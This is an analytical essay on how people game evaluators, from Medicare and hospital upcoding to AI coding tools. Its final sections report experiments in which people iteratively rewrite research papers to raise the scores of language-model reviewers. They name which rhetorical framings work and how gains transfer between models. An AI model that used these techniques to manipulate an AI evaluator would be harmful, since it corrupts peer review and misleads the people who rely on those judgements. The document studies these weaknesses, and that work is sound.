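Geruso and Layton studied real movements of this kind from 2006 to 2011. Medicare had just introduced drug coverage, which people could get only through private insurers, and enrolment in private plans grew quickly but at very different rates across 3,128 counties. For each 10-percentage-point increase in private enrolment, a county's average risk score rose by 0.64 points in the following year. Risk scores were therefore 6.4% higher in private plans than they would have been for the same people in traditional Medicare. By the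 second year the difference was 8.7%.

The method would fail if private plans happened to grow fastest in counties where people were becoming sicker, but the timing of the increase is good evidence against this. Medicare calculates each year's risk score from the previous year's diagnoses, so people who switch to a private plan keep their old codes for the first year. Extra coding should therefore raise the county average only from the second year, while worsening health should raise it immediately. Geruso and Layton found almost no effect in the year of the switch.

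Growth in private enrolment was also unrelated to measures that insurers cannot influence through coding: death rates, the part of the risk score that depends only on age and sex, and the number of cancers recorded by an independent registry. If the 6.4% increase reflected a real change in health, it would be equivalent to 39% of the county's Medicare population becoming diabetic.

A second comparison followed people in Massachusetts as they moved from their previous insurance into Medicare at 65. Before 65, people who later chose a private plan had lower risk scores than those who later chose traditional Medicare, and the gap was stable. Afterwards, scores grew faster in private plans, and by the end of three years they had risen about 10% relative to scores in traditional Medicare. The average relative increase over the whole period was about 5%. This estimate is probably too low, because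 the claims data did not include diagnoses that insurers had added by reviewing charts.

The extra diagnoses were not necessarily false. Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for anything from diagnostic services that patients value to fraud, so they measured coding intensity, whether or not the coding was legitimate. Some of the increase may reflect fuller reporting. In their Massachusetts data, people who joined private plans became more likely to see a doctor at all, which could lead to more diagnoses. But scores also rose faster in private plans among people who were receiving care anyway.

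### Why integration with doctors matters

Insurers depend on doctors to diagnose patients and record the diagnoses, but doctors have little reason to spend time on this unless they share in the proceeds. Geruso and Layton found that plans with closer ties to doctors had much higher coding intensity. Plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups produced risk scores about 16% above traditional Medicare's, compared with 6% in other private plans.

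Insurers and doctors interviewed for the study said that an integrated plan can pay a group of doctors partly or wholly according to its patients' risk scores, and that the group's leaders can then put pressure on doctors whose patients have low scores. Private fee-for-service plans were at the other extreme. At the time, they mostly had no network of doctors and paid doctors standard Medicare rates for each procedure. These plans could still review charts or send a nurse to a member's home, but they couldn't reward a doctor for recording more diagnoses. Their coding intensity was higher than traditional Medicare's but lower than that of plans with managed networks.

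The large difference is what one would expect if the main obstacle to more intense coding is getting doctors to cooperate. But integrated plans may also differ in other ways that affect diagnoses, as Geruso and Layton acknowledge. These plans may, for instance, be better at noticing illness.

### The 2026 estimates and the dispute over them

In March 2026, MedPAC projected that Medicare would spend $76 billion (14%) more on people in private plans that year than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only about $22 billion of the difference.

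Most of the rest comes from "favourable selection". Two 75-year-olds with diabetes can have identical risk scores even if one sees doctors constantly and the other hardly ever, and Medicare pays an insurer the same for both. If people of the second kind are more likely to join private plans, insurers receive an average payment for members who cost less than average, even if every diagnosis is correct and coding is the same everywhere. MedPAC puts this effect at $57 billion. The two effects add up to $79 billion, and without them private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

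Favourable selection isn't gaming in the sense used here, because nobody has changed what the evaluator sees. It also differs from the selection that Geruso and Layton had to deal with, which involved members with low risk scores. MedPAC's estimate concerns members who cost less than their scores predict.

MedPAC estimates that coding raised risk scores in private plans to 14% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024. It projects that a revised risk model will lower this gap to 10% in 2026. CMS then cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9%, which would leave the 2026 scores roughly 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035).

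Coding intensity varies widely between insurers. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans that coded less intensely than Medicare's payment cut assumes, so Medicare took more from these plans than their extra coding had brought in. Eight insurers had average coding intensity more than 20% above traditional Medicare's. Among the ten largest insurers, eight exceeded the cut by at least 5 percentage points. Insurers that code intensely can use the money to offer extra benefits, such as dental care, and so attract members from those that don't.

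Insurers usually reply that they document illness more fully, and that the real problem is under-recording in traditional Medicare. MedPAC accepts that fuller documentation is one cause of the gap, along with fraud and others. But it considers the payments too high whatever the cause, because the value of each diagnosis is based on traditional Medicare's incomplete records. That reasoning is a good guide to what Medicare should pay, but it doesn't show how much gaming there is, so the $22 billion is not a measure of gaming.

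Geruso and Layton argue instead that even true diagnoses can cost more to find than they are worth. An insurer will pay a contractor $1.00 to search charts for codes worth $1.50 to it, whether or not any patient benefits. Often neither the patient nor the doctor learns that the insurer has added a diagnosis, so it cannot improve treatment.

Insurers also dispute MedPAC's method, and its figures are imprecise. A year earlier, MedPAC projected that Medicare would spend 20% more on people in private plans in 2025. It has since cut that to 17%, almost entirely because new data indicated less intense coding than it had assumed. The 2026 projection relies on coding data from 2024 and selection data from 2023, so it may need a similar revision.

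MedPAC defends its estimates by comparing them with insurers' bids, which state their expected spending. If there were no favourable selection and no extra coding, the 2026 bids would imply that private plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would on the same people. With both effects included, the figure is 18%. Three recent studies estimated the actual saving at between 12% and 16%, much closer to 18% than to 28%. But MedPAC concedes that two of them used small and unrepresentative samples and that the third only partly adjusted for differences between the two populations. The comparison also tests selection and coding together, so it can't show whether MedPAC attributed too much of the total to one and too little to the other.

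### How the model's predictions fare

Larger payoff gaps brought larger responses, as the strategic classification model predicts, and Dafny's result is the clearest case. In Germany, the link is strong at thresholds from 1,000 grams upwards, where each additional €1,000 went with a rise of 5 to 6 percentage points in the share of babies hospitals shifted below the threshold. Staff were less likely to lower the recorded weight of babies in critical condition, for whom the hospital would receive a flat €3,037, whatever their weight, if they died within four days.

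But the size of the payment doesn't fully explain the shifting. The 875-gram threshold brought the largest extra payment and the fewest shifted babies. Few babies are that small, but far more were shifted at the 750- and 1,000-gram thresholds. Jürges and Köberlein suspect that 875 is hard to remember, while 1,000 and 1,500 grams are familiar medical boundaries. When they followed individual thresholds over time, changes in the payment had only a weak effect on shifting. People seem to respond to the large incentives they know about, which falls short of the exact best response in the model.

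The evidence also supports the prediction that reported inputs change while quality does not. Hospitals changed their coding after 1988 but mostly left treatment alone, and the German babies received the same care. The extra money was not necessarily wasted, since NBER reports that the hospitals in Dafny's study spent it on patient care across all diagnoses. Private Medicare plans fit the prediction less well, because some of their extra codes came from additional doctor visits, which may have helped patients.

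There is less evidence that the inputs that are easiest to game change first. Some findings suggest it. Hospitals altered secondary diagnoses rather than admissions, chose between two illnesses that are hard to tell apart, and, when they falsified babies' weights, usually recorded a weight within 20 grams of a threshold. But none of these studies measured how hard several inputs were to game and compared how much each one changed. German hospitals could have been a good test, since keeping certain babies on a ventilator for 121 hours instead of 120 brought in about €20,000 more. Unlike a false weight, an unnecessary hour on a ventilator can harm the baby, so the model would predict less of it. Jürges and Köberlein had no data on this.

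The difference between 16% in provider-owned plans and 6% in others is what the model predicts if integration makes coding cheaper. Among hospitals, Dafny, like Silverman and Skinner, found more upcoding at for-profits, which Dafny and Dranove explain by cost and willingness. Upcoding takes software and trained staff, and consultants can charge millions of dollars a year, but a chain can spread the expense over many hospitals. Not-for-profit managers may also avoid grey areas to keep their community's trust, while one for-profit chain based its managers' bonuses on how often their hospitals coded complications. Among private Medicare plans, by contrast, Geruso and Layton found no significant difference between for-profit and not-for-profit insurers.

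The model can treat staff's reluctance to falsify records as a deterrent to gaming, but financial gain doesn't explain when staff are reluctant. German doctors and midwives were more likely to lower the recorded weight of babies who were less mature than others of the same weight, and who would therefore probably need longer and more expensive care. The hospital had no financial reason to favour these babies, because it had to treat them anyway and would gain the same amount by lowering a healthier baby's recorded weight. Jürges and Köberlein think staff find it easier to falsify a weight when the higher payment seems to match what the baby's care will cost.

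## How gaming is learned and spreads

Real submitters take time to respond to a new rule, whereas in the strategic classification model everybody responds at once. Falsified birth weights in German hospitals, for instance, were far more common in 2010 than in 2003, when the new payments began, probably in part because staff needed time to learn how much a few grams could change the payment.

If the evaluator publishes its rule, as Medicare does, a submitter can read it and calculate how each change would affect the result. Otherwise submitters learn mainly from past verdicts, and a hospital that files thousands of claims a year gets far more of these than an applicant who sends out thirty CVs. Submitters also copy others who seem to be doing well, or hire specialists who have learned the rule while working for other clients. Software spreads gaming furthest, because the buyer doesn't have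 to understand the rule.

But a submitter can know exactly what the rule rewards and still fail to act on it, as many American hospitals did after 2008.

### The heart failure codes

When CMS introduced its finer set of DRGs for fiscal year 2008, it also changed the severity it assigned to many diagnoses. Sacarny (2018), in *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, followed the effect on heart failure, a very common illness.

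The old system had two severity levels, and by the time of the reform nearly 80% of inpatients were in the higher one. Heart failure was a major reason, because every code for it counted as high severity. Hospitals overwhelmingly used the vaguest of these codes, "congestive heart failure, unspecified", although patients with that code cost no more than average to treat. CMS replaced the two levels with three and moved the vague code to the lowest. It put the detailed codes, which specify the part of the heartbeat affected and sometimes whether the condition is acute or chronic, in the middle or top level.

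A few words in a patient's chart could now increase what Medicare paid a hospital. In 2009, a detailed code for chronic heart failure brought in an average of $227 more than the vague code, and one for acute heart failure brought in $2,143 more. These averages include patients for whom the code made no difference because they had another serious diagnosis. Medicare paid about $10,400 for the average heart failure patient. Hospitals that gave every such patient a detailed code could expect 2.9% more revenue from Medicare, when they were making a small loss on its inpatients. In total, about $2 billion a year was at stake.

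Hospitals captured 30% of the available revenue within weeks of the reform. Some of this took no effort, because some patients, fewer than 15%, were already receiving detailed codes. The rest must have come mostly from hospitals that had read the new rule, since they had not had time to learn from verdicts or from other hospitals. Progress was slow after that, and by the end of 2010 hospitals were capturing about 52%, leaving roughly $1 billion a year unclaimed.

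### Why hospitals left half the money

A hospital may submit a detailed code only if a doctor has written the details in the chart. Medicare pays the doctor the same with or without those details, and a busy doctor may have more urgent things to write about. The hospital can't easily pay doctors for the extra detail, because federal anti-kickback laws restrict what it may reward them for. Sacarny interviewed 18 finance chiefs at a large for-profit chain, and all said they used no financial incentives to encourage coding.

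Hospitals therefore have to press doctors repeatedly for details. Coders can send a chart back to the doctor with a question, called a query. Managers can hand out scorecards showing how often each doctor's notes lead to well-paid codes, or redesign the forms so that the details take less time to enter. They can also hire more experienced coders, or buy software that suggests high-value codes and prompts staff to query the doctor about them. All of this costs money, and some hospitals do it much better than others.

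Sacarny measured how much hospitals differed in getting doctors to document heart failure in detail. About a fifth of the doctors worked at more than one hospital. If one of them documented heart failure in detail for 70% of similar patients at one hospital and 50% at another, the hospitals were the likely reason. These doctors linked 2,831 hospitals, which let him separate each hospital's influence from that of its doctors.

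In 2010 the average hospital gave a detailed code to 55% of its heart failure patients, with a standard deviation across hospitals of 20 percentage points. Adjusting for differences between patients reduced this to 15 points, and adjusting for doctors as well brought it to 16. Sacarny concludes from this that four-fifths of the variation reflects hospitals' differing ability to get documentation from doctors. That fraction is a ratio of standard deviations (16/20). As a share of variance, the more usual measure, it would be 64%. Doctors varied almost as much as hospitals did, with a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for hospitals.

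Lack of knowledge can't explain much of the variation between hospitals, because a doctor who writes "acute systolic heart failure" at one hospital knows how to write it at another. Imitation between neighbouring hospitals doesn't seem to have been decisive either, since at least three-quarters of the variation remained after Sacarny took account of region. Hospitals could still have copied one another through national consultants or trade publications.

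Hospitals with higher heart attack survival used detailed billing codes more often and were among the first to adopt them. Those with a survival rate one standard deviation above average used the codes for 3 percentage points more of their patients, after adjusting for differences in doctors and patients. Hospitals that employed their doctors used the codes for 2.4 percentage points more, though this result is only borderline significant. Similarly, Geruso and Layton found that insurers owned by doctors or hospitals code most intensely. These are all correlations, and good management could explain them.

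For-profit hospitals did not clearly lead in using the detailed codes, although earlier studies had found that they upcoded more. This may be partly because hospitals did not have to exaggerate. Every case of heart failure has a type, so a hospital could use a detailed code for every heart failure patient without making a false claim, and CMS had changed the prices because it wanted this information. Most of the increase was probably fuller reporting, since doctors who could diagnose heart failure usually knew enough to specify the type, and the rate of heart scans did not change perceptibly around the reform.

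Some of the coding in Sacarny's study could still be gaming. Sacarny did not check the codes against patients' charts, and coding guidelines allow hospitals to code a diagnosis that the doctor calls "probable". The word "acute" was also worth nine times as much as "chronic". The study is best read as evidence of how a profitable way of reporting spreads, whether or not the reports are true. False reporting might spread more slowly, because staff also have to overcome their scruples and their fear of an audit.

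### Electronic records

If paperwork is the obstacle, anything that makes paperwork easier should increase coding. Gowrisankaran and colleagues tested this with the same reform by comparing hospitals with and without electronic medical records. After the reform, hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of the top billing codes, but only for patients who did not have surgery. They attribute this to the reform demanding more information, which electronic records made easier to supply, particularly for non-surgical patients.

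They also found that hospitals recorded more complex diagnoses in response to higher payments before the reform, but not after it. They suggest that the cost of coding had come to matter more than the size of the payment. So the prediction that larger payoff gaps bring larger responses may fail when staff have no time to record more.

Sacarny's results are weaker. Hospitals with advanced electronic records, in which doctors enter notes or orders directly, used detailed heart failure codes for 2.4 percentage points more patients than hospitals with basic systems. The difference fell to 1.5 points, and was no longer significant, once he adjusted for doctors. Hospitals with basic systems used the detailed codes no more often than the few that had none. Sacarny also mentions a 2014 study by Agha, which found that hospital payments rose after hospitals adopted electronic records, but that more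 intense coding explained only 7% of the rise. So electronic records probably helped hospitals code more, but not by much, and doctors still had to type the details themselves.

### AI tools and anaemia after childbirth

AI takes over much of that work. "Ambient" scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the notes. Coding tools then search the notes, laboratory results and older records for diagnoses that could go on the bill. A doctor must still approve the text, but the hospital no longer has to persuade the doctor to write it.

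Vendors advertise the financial benefits of their tools. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, cite one vendor that promises $13,000 of extra revenue per clinician per year from ambient listening. Another promises a fivefold return on a coding tool from the first day, without any change in how staff work. These are sales claims, but if the second is even roughly right, such a tool removes most of what slowed hospitals down after 2008.

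Wennberg and colleagues wrote their study for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers. Its members pay hospital bills and would benefit from lower ones, which is a reason to read the study with care. The study covers hospital claims for privately insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. The share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where coding grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

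The most detailed evidence comes from maternity wards. A woman who loses a lot of blood during childbirth can develop anaemia, and recording it can move her stay into a better-paid DRG. Severe cases often need a blood transfusion, which appears on the claim. Wennberg and colleagues therefore compared the rates of recorded anaemia and transfusion at hospitals where recorded anaemia had grown by more than 30% with the rates at other hospitals.

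| | Anaemia recorded, spring 2022 | Anaemia recorded, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with high growth in anaemia coding | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Diagnoses tripled in the first group of hospitals, while transfusions rose by half. The association concludes that the patients were no sicker, but about half of the increase in diagnoses could be cases that the group had previously failed to record. The researchers selected this group for its growth in the diagnosis, and it started well below the others. About half of its increase only brought it up to the level that the other hospitals reached in 2025.

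The other half is harder to explain in this way. In 2022, the high-growth hospitals recorded 5 cases of anaemia for every transfusion, compared with about 7 elsewhere. By 2025 they recorded about 10, while the figure elsewhere had barely changed. The extra cases may still have been real but mild, since doctors often treat mild anaemia with iron, and the analysis did not count iron treatment.

An audit provides more direct evidence of gaming. At one hospital system, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. A Blue Cross insurer had its own obstetrician review cases there and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. If that is right, most of the diagnoses should not have been billed. But the insurer chose one of the most extreme systems in the country and judged the cases itself, so the result can't be generalised to other hospitals.

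### The September estimate and the hospitals' reply

In September 2026 the association published a new estimate that more complex billing had cost its member insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, for example, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. The association also analysed anaemia diagnoses and again saw no matching rise in transfusions.

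The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the sum comes to less than $5 per person per year. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had earlier suggested a much larger figure for the whole country, writing in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* that $2.3 billion of spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. Most of that spending was for outpatients, whom the maternity study did not cover.

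Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes a finding from the September analysis that many of the added diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for AI tools to find. A person would have to read through the chart to notice a slightly low reading, and might not bother if it were worth little, but software can check every reading of every patient at almost no extra cost.

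Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published the month before the September estimate, attributes the rise in coding intensity to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the move of simpler cases to outpatient care. It also cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index from 2019 to 2024, treating the index as a measure of how ill patients are. But the index is an average of DRG weights, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker.

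The other explanations are reasonable for a slow, general increase. If simple cases move elsewhere, the remaining patients really are sicker on average, and any estimate that counts the whole increase as excess coding is too high. But ageing seems unlikely to have tripled anaemia among women giving birth, and new guidelines seem unlikely to have affected some hospitals so much more than others. The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy, since many describe their members as sicker when their own payments depend on it. The record of Medicare Advantage supports this complaint, but the complaint is irrelevant to whether the hospitals' codes are accurate.

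The hospitals responded to the September figure by saying that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools' effect on spending, quality or access, Bot Mutiny reports. The companies that sell the tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Razia Hashmi, who is responsible for clinical affairs at the Blue Cross association of insurers, conceded to reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding", though she thinks upcoding is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

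Neither side can show what AI contributed, because claims do not record whether a person or a program found a diagnosis. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, press releases about new tools, and surveys, including one in which nearly 33% of US hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024. Other changes could produce the same pattern. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a commentary from the billing trade, notes that some hospitals' documentation departments don't review maternity cases, and that those that do often record this kind of anaemia. A hospital that assigned a human reviewer to its maternity ward might therefore see a sudden jump in recorded cases.

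A better test would compare each hospital's coding before and after it switched on its AI tools with coding at hospitals that adopted them later. Vendors and hospitals have the dates needed to do this. Until someone runs that test, the Blue Cross figures are fair evidence that coding intensity is rising faster than treatment at some hospitals, but weak evidence that AI is the cause.

### Rehearsing on a copy of the evaluator

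People judged by an AI evaluator have no published formula to consult. But if the evaluator is a language model, they may be able to ask the same model, or a similar one, to score a draft, which they couldn't do with a human recruiter.

To estimate how much rehearsal helps, suppose that rewording a submission without changing its substance moves its score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points out of 100. A submitter has a language model write several versions, scores them all and submits the one with the highest score. The table below shows the average gain for different numbers of versions, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. The last column is for a submitter who rehearses on a different model, where the score changes from rewording have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the real evaluator.

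| Versions tried | Gain if the copy is exact | Gain if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |

The submitter gains without understanding the rule, and even a poor copy is useful. Returns diminish quickly. The first ten versions bring nearly half the gain of a thousand, so anyone can get much of the benefit in an evening. A submitter who studies which changes worked and builds on them should do better than one who picks from random versions. How much rewording changes a score varies between evaluators and has to be measured by experiment.

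Rehearsal can also improve the work itself. An author who gives a draft to an AI reviewer may learn that a proof has a gap and fix it. The same session may also produce a more flattering abstract, and the evaluator sees only the revised paper.

### Imitation and advice from language models

Submitters who can't rehearse can still copy others who succeeded. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* models people who imitate the features of those who qualify, without knowing in advance exactly what they will end up with. An applicant copying a friend's successful CV seems closer to this model than to the standard one, in which people choose their exact best response.

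A trick that spreads by imitation can stay rare for several rounds and then quickly become common. Suppose that 1% of submitters have discovered a trick that works, and that in each round everyone else sees one other submitter's work at random and adopts the trick if it is there. After five rounds, 28% are using it, and after eight, 92% are. An evaluator that checks for gaming early will find very little, and may then have only a few rounds to react. If consultants or software teach the trick to 10% of submitters at the start, 97% are using it after five rounds.

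A trick harms the evaluator most when it is midway through spreading, because, as Frankel and Kartik showed, gaming does harm only when people differ in how much of it they do. When half of the submitters use the trick, a high score may come from either merit or the trick.

Language models could shorten the process of learning to game an evaluator, since they can advise people who haven't seen a successful example. *How Strategic Agents Respond* simulated people with different profiles who asked language models how to respond to an algorithm in hiring, lending, school admissions and two other settings, and compared the results with the theoretical best responses. The advice usually moved people's scores in the same direction as the best responses, but raised them less and tended to spread effort more evenly across the algorithm's inputs.

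Ebrahimi and colleagues' human participants made a similar mistake by giving too little time to the most important part of an application. Someone who relies on a model for advice may therefore make mistakes similar to those people make on their own. But the study used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current ones may come closer to the best response. Submitters who can rehearse also have less need of good advice, because they can see from the scores which suggestions worked.

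### Does cheaper gaming spread wider and faster?

The strategic classification model's fifth prediction was that gaming spreads more widely and more quickly when it is easier. The evidence that it spreads more widely is reasonably good. Under the same payment rules, hospitals with electronic records reported more top codes than hospitals without them, although the difference includes true codes as well as gaming. The growth in minor diagnoses that software can identify from a laboratory result is also consistent with the prediction, if AI is causing it. So far, however, the largest increases are at a minority of hospitals.

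There is little evidence yet that gaming spreads faster when it is cheaper. Hospitals captured 30% of the heart failure revenue within weeks in 2008, mostly with human coders, whereas the rise in anaemia coding took almost three years. These cases aren't directly comparable, because the price changed for every hospital on the same day in 2008, while hospitals adopt AI tools one at a time. The average could therefore rise slowly even if coding jumped suddenly at individual hospitals.

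The prediction about speed also relied on the assumptions that submitters are held back by not knowing what works, and that easier attempts help them find out. After 2008, hospitals knew what worked and were waiting for their doctors to write it down. Job applicants and authors can change their own text whenever they like, but have to guess what the evaluator rewards. Easy rehearsal should therefore speed up gaming more for them than it would have for the hospitals.

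## What moves an AI evaluator's score when merit is held fixed

How much people gain by rehearsing on a copy of the evaluator depends on how far wording alone can move a score. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly for AI reviewers of research papers. In a typical experiment, a language model reviews a paper, software rewrites the text without adding results, and the model reviews the new version.

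### Three experiments on research papers

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, each with an AI review, and had it rewrite every paper once, for about $0.25 per paper. They tried four instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Across the 24 combinations, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Nobody corrected the rewritten papers, and some contained new interpretations that the experiments did not support, so the content was only roughly constant.

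Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, set stricter limits on edits and searched harder for ones that raised scores. They used more than 500 recent preprints not yet published in a journal or conference, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. Their software could freely rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could rephrase the methods and the analysis of results, but not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. It edited each paper for up to eight rounds, used the AI reviews from each round to plan the next, and kept a new version only if the reviews improved. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The gain was largest when Claude Sonnet 4 was the reviewer (from 3.80 to 5.27) and smallest with GPT-5-mini (from 5.12 to 6.03).

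The repeated search explains much of the difference between the two results. On a subset of papers, a single rewrite in the style of Baumann and colleagues raised Sonnet 4's scores by 0.33 points, while the full search raised them by 1.53. Eight rounds of revision with a fixed set of edits, chosen without considering the reviewer's specific complaints, raised them by 0.90. Keeping the best of several versions can also inflate the score by chance, but Sonnet 4's scores typically varied by only 0.28 points between reviews of the same paper, so chance would add only about 0.2 points to the best of eight versions with three reviews each.

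Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of 100 papers, about 3.5% of the text. Conferences had rejected 80 of the papers, half written by humans and half by AI. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed each paper eight times before the change and eight times after, and only a statistically significant rise in scores counted as a success. Using the best of three ways of rewording, the researchers succeeded with about 38% of the rejected papers, compared with at most about 15% expected by chance. One of the three ways deliberately exaggerated the paper's contributions, but the most effective was to write a new abstract that stayed faithful to the paper.

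Successful rephrasing raised the score by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages leave out the failures, so they can't be compared with the 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues found across all their papers. Rephrasing succeeded most often on papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, at a rate above 50%. Results were weaker for the other 20 papers, which were about twice as long and had been published in *Nature Communications*. A new abstract worked for four of them (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and for one (5%) with GPT 5.4 Mini, and one success in 20 is what chance would produce.

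### How often scores rise by themselves

An AI reviewer can give the same paper different scores on different runs, so some papers will gain even if nobody edits them. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, measured this effect using a freely downloadable model, Qwen3.6-35B, and 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main conferences on language technology. When the model repeatedly reviewed the unedited papers, 27% ended with a higher score than they started with and 28% with a lower one. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 36% ended higher and 22% lower. The edits clearly helped, but many of the papers that gained might have done so without them.

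Hatzel and colleagues also tried an instruction modelled on Baumann and colleagues', but without the parts that could change a paper's substance. It had no significant effect. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore have come from changes of substance, although the two experiments also used different reviewers and scales. Allowing the model to invent results helped less than cosmetic edits did. The model rarely did so, and the changes it did make may have left the papers inconsistent.

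### Framing, polish and criticism

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of wording affect scores by changing one aspect of a paper at a time, in both directions. For example, one version might stress how well the paper's results compared with earlier ones, while another played this down. Two models rewrote 120 ICLR 2026 papers, and five models reviewed the rewritten versions. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score, on a ten-point scale.

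| Aspect of the paper | Rewritten in this direction | Change | Rewritten in the opposite direction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Stresses favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 |
| Novelty | Assertive claims | +0.19 | Cautious claims | −0.35 |
| Scope | Broad | +0.14 | Narrow | −0.29 |
| Contributions | Explicitly signposted | +0.19 | Woven into the text | +0.05 |
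| Technical language | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | Sophisticated | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 |

Vocabulary made almost no difference. The large effects came from how the paper presented its evidence, novelty and reach. Cautious claims about novelty and reach lowered the score more than bold claims raised it, so careful authors who describe their results modestly would lose points.

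Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When their software rewrote the comparison with earlier work, 49% of rounds produced a new best version. The rate was 45% for expanding the discussion, 30% for reformatting tables and 28% for polishing the prose. These rates isolate the effect of each edit less well than the results in the table, because the software chose its edits in response to the reviews and often made several at once.

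It was also easier to add praise to a review than to remove criticism. The reviewers saw greater strengths in 86% of rounds, but their criticism became milder in only 68% and harsher in the rest. A paper could gain even so: in 16% of the rounds that raised the overall score, the criticism had become more severe. (Another language model compared the reviews. On pairs of human reviews with very different ratings, it identified the more favourable one at least 85% of the time.)

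One paper in this experiment went from 3 (reject) to 6 (weak accept). The AI reviewer had first criticised it for using only two datasets. After the software described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes", the reviewer repeated the phrase as praise, though it still objected, more mildly, to the narrow scope. It also repeated the new text's claim that the work was the first of its kind.

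This suggests that AI reviewers partly treat a paper's description of itself as evidence about the paper. But where a paper lacked important experiments, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, however the software presented it.

### Do the gains carry over to other reviewers?

An author usually doesn't know which model will review a paper, so Yang and colleagues took a smaller set of papers they had edited to score well with one model and tested them on the other models.

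| Edited to please | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 | Gain with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

The average gain was 1.42 points when the reviewer was the model the software had tested its edits on, and 0.88 when it was a different model. Changing the review form mattered less. Papers edited for ICLR's form gained 1.20 points with that form, 0.60 with the NeurIPS form and 0.53 with the ICML form. The last two use a scale from 1 to 6, so all three gains were between 11% and 13% of the available range. Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that rephrased abstracts succeeded less often with a different model or instruction, but that the gains were similar in size when they did succeed.

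Most of these reviewers are now several generations old. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the newest models in any of the peer-review experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is among today's strongest. Both were harder to game. GPT-5.5's scores moved less than those of GPT-5 mini, and Sonnet 5 tended to lower its score after any rewrite, by about 0.1 points on average for the directions in the left half of the table and 0.3 for their opposites. Even so, when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers twice, with a review in between, the share that GPT-5.5 rated weak accept or higher rose by 21 percentage points.

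Li, Wang and colleagues told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation for its own sake. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but rewriting still changed them about as much as before.

### Should clearer papers score higher?

Conferences ask reviewers to consider how well a paper is written. If a rewrite makes a paper clearer, the paper may deserve a higher score, and the rewrite would not be gaming.

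Yang and colleagues accept that clarity can justify a better review, but argue that the reviewers mistook better presentation for better science. A paper that uses two datasets has the same evidence however it describes them. The abstract experiment supports this argument. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, and the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones by a standard statistical measure. Baumann and colleagues add that even if rewriting makes individual papers clearer, it has the drawback of making them more alike. The similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose by 6.5%.

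The reply is convincing about the datasets but less convincing about other edits to the same paper. The reviewer had also complained that the paper did not analyse how much computation its method needed. The software added that analysis and the complaint disappeared, as it should when an author fixes a problem.

Yang and colleagues also had three people compare 30 original papers with their edited versions, without knowing which was which. These reviewers judged the scientific content to be the same in only 20 of the pairs. The experimental set-up had barely changed, but the main claims scored only 0.97 out of 2 for similarity. The experiment therefore did not fully hold merit fixed, although a bolder claim based on the same evidence hardly deserves a higher score.

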